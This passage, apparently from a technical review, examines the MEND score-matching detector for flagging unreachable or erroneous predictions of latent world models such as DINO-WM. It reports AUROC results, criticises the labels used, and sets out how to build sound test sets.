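|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner, correct | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom-left corner | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside the wall | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The first factor is enough to reject the wall, but only the second can reject the bottom-left corner.

Alrasheed and colleagues drop the denominator because it is the same for every prediction from one query. But a detector with a single threshold also compares predictions from different queries. Without the denominator, the correct predictions for "up" and "down" get scores of 0.5 and 0.3, although both outcomes are certain.

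The first factor also depends on the policy that produced the log, since

p(ẑ | z) = Σ_a π(a | z) p(ẑ | z, a)

where π(a | z) is how often that policy chose each action. If the log never contained a move down from this cell, the bottom-left corner would have a probability of zero, just like the wall. Alrasheed and colleagues describe the factor as a property of the environment's dynamics, but it can't distinguish an unreachable state from one that the logged actions never produced.

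### How MEND scores a prediction

MEND uses only the first factor. Instead of estimating the density itself, it trains a network s to estimate the gradient of the log-density, which statisticians call the score. Training takes a logged pair of latent states z and z′, adds Gaussian noise σε to z′, and minimises

σ² ‖s(z′ + σε | z, σ) + ε/σ‖²

The network thus learns the direction from the noisy state back towards plausible successors of z. Boney and colleagues' denoising autoencoder learns similarly, but on whole transitions, including the action.

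The detection score is ‖s(ẑ | z, σ)‖², the squared length of the arrow at the predicted state. If the noise is small and ẑ is a distance r from the nearest plausible state, the arrow's length is about r/σ². Like the denoising penalty, this score can be zero halfway between two equally likely outcomes, so a model that wrongly averages them could get a low score.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on DINO-WM, whose latent state has 196 parts, one for each patch of the image. They trained the score network on real transitions from about 500 trajectories, without using any of the world model's predictions. Computing the score takes about half as long as one prediction by the world model.

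| Environment | MEND, AUROC | Gaussian density, AUROC | MEND, locating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| PointMaze | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The last column shows how well the score identifies the wrong patches within an image, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score 0.50. MEND located errors better on PointMaze, even though it detected them less well there. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the errors there are concentrated in a few patches.

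The Gaussian detector fits a single bell-shaped distribution to valid states, and Alrasheed and colleagues call it a weak baseline. They did not compare MEND with ensemble disagreement or nearest-neighbour distance. Giving MEND's network the action as well did not improve detection on Wall, where the AUROC was 0.80 or 0.78 depending on how the network received the action. The second factor alone performed at chance, as explained in the discussion of planners.

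### What MEND's labels measure

The labels mark the worse half of the predictions as incorrect, and would do so even if the world model were nearly perfect. MEND's AUROC of 0.80 therefore does not measure how well it recognises unreachable states.

The labels could also give a perfect reachability detector a low AUROC. Suppose 10% of all predictions show impossible states, and all of these are in the worse half, which is labelled incorrect. A perfect detector flags exactly these predictions, which are only a fifth of those labelled incorrect, so its AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

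Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are a proxy. They argue that in a deterministic environment each query has only one possible next state, so a large error means that the predicted state is not a possible outcome. This holds both for a prediction that puts the agent inside a wall and for one that moves it down instead of up, but the results do not show how well MEND detects each kind of error.

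Alrasheed and colleagues also used the score to correct predictions by moving them a short way in the direction it gives. This reduced the latent error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. They note that no such correction can repair an error that leads to another plausible state, because the score doesn't point towards the right one. They did not test whether the corrected predictions improve planning.

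### What a sound test set contains

A sound test set consists mainly of reachable queries with known outcomes. The safest way to get them is to start the environment normally and take actions, since every state along the way is then reachable. States created by loading arbitrary numbers into a simulator may be unreachable.

Researchers can create unsupported queries by removing a region or an action from the log, training the model on the rest, and testing it on what they removed. They should report results separately for new states, new actions in familiar states, and new combinations of familiar states and actions, because many scores detect only some of these. The test set should also include queries that a planner chose while searching for good predictions.

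Each query needs one label for support and another for prediction error. The error limit should come from the task, such as 10 centimetres for a robot in a narrow corridor, so that a better model has fewer errors. Normal and anomalous cases also need to come from matching time steps, for the reasons shown in the tests of changed dynamics.

Researchers can check a predicted state by simulating every action from the current state, or a large sample if the actions are continuous. If no action leads close to the predicted state, that state is probably unreachable. If only actions other than the one given to the model lead close to it, the prediction is a wrong action outcome. Researchers can also create wrong outcomes by presenting the true result of one action as the prediction for another.

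Impossible inputs are still worth testing, because a broken sensor can produce them. Researchers should report the AUROC for these inputs separately.

The grid shows why each query needs separate labels for support and error. Suppose the model is wrong on 5 of the 12 unseen pairs and on 1 of the 20 seen pairs. A detector that flags exactly the unseen pairs has an AUROC of 1 for support. It flags 5 of the 6 wrong predictions but also 7 of the 26 correct ones, so its AUROC for error is 0.78. The sixth wrong prediction is a silent error that a test graded only on support would not reveal.
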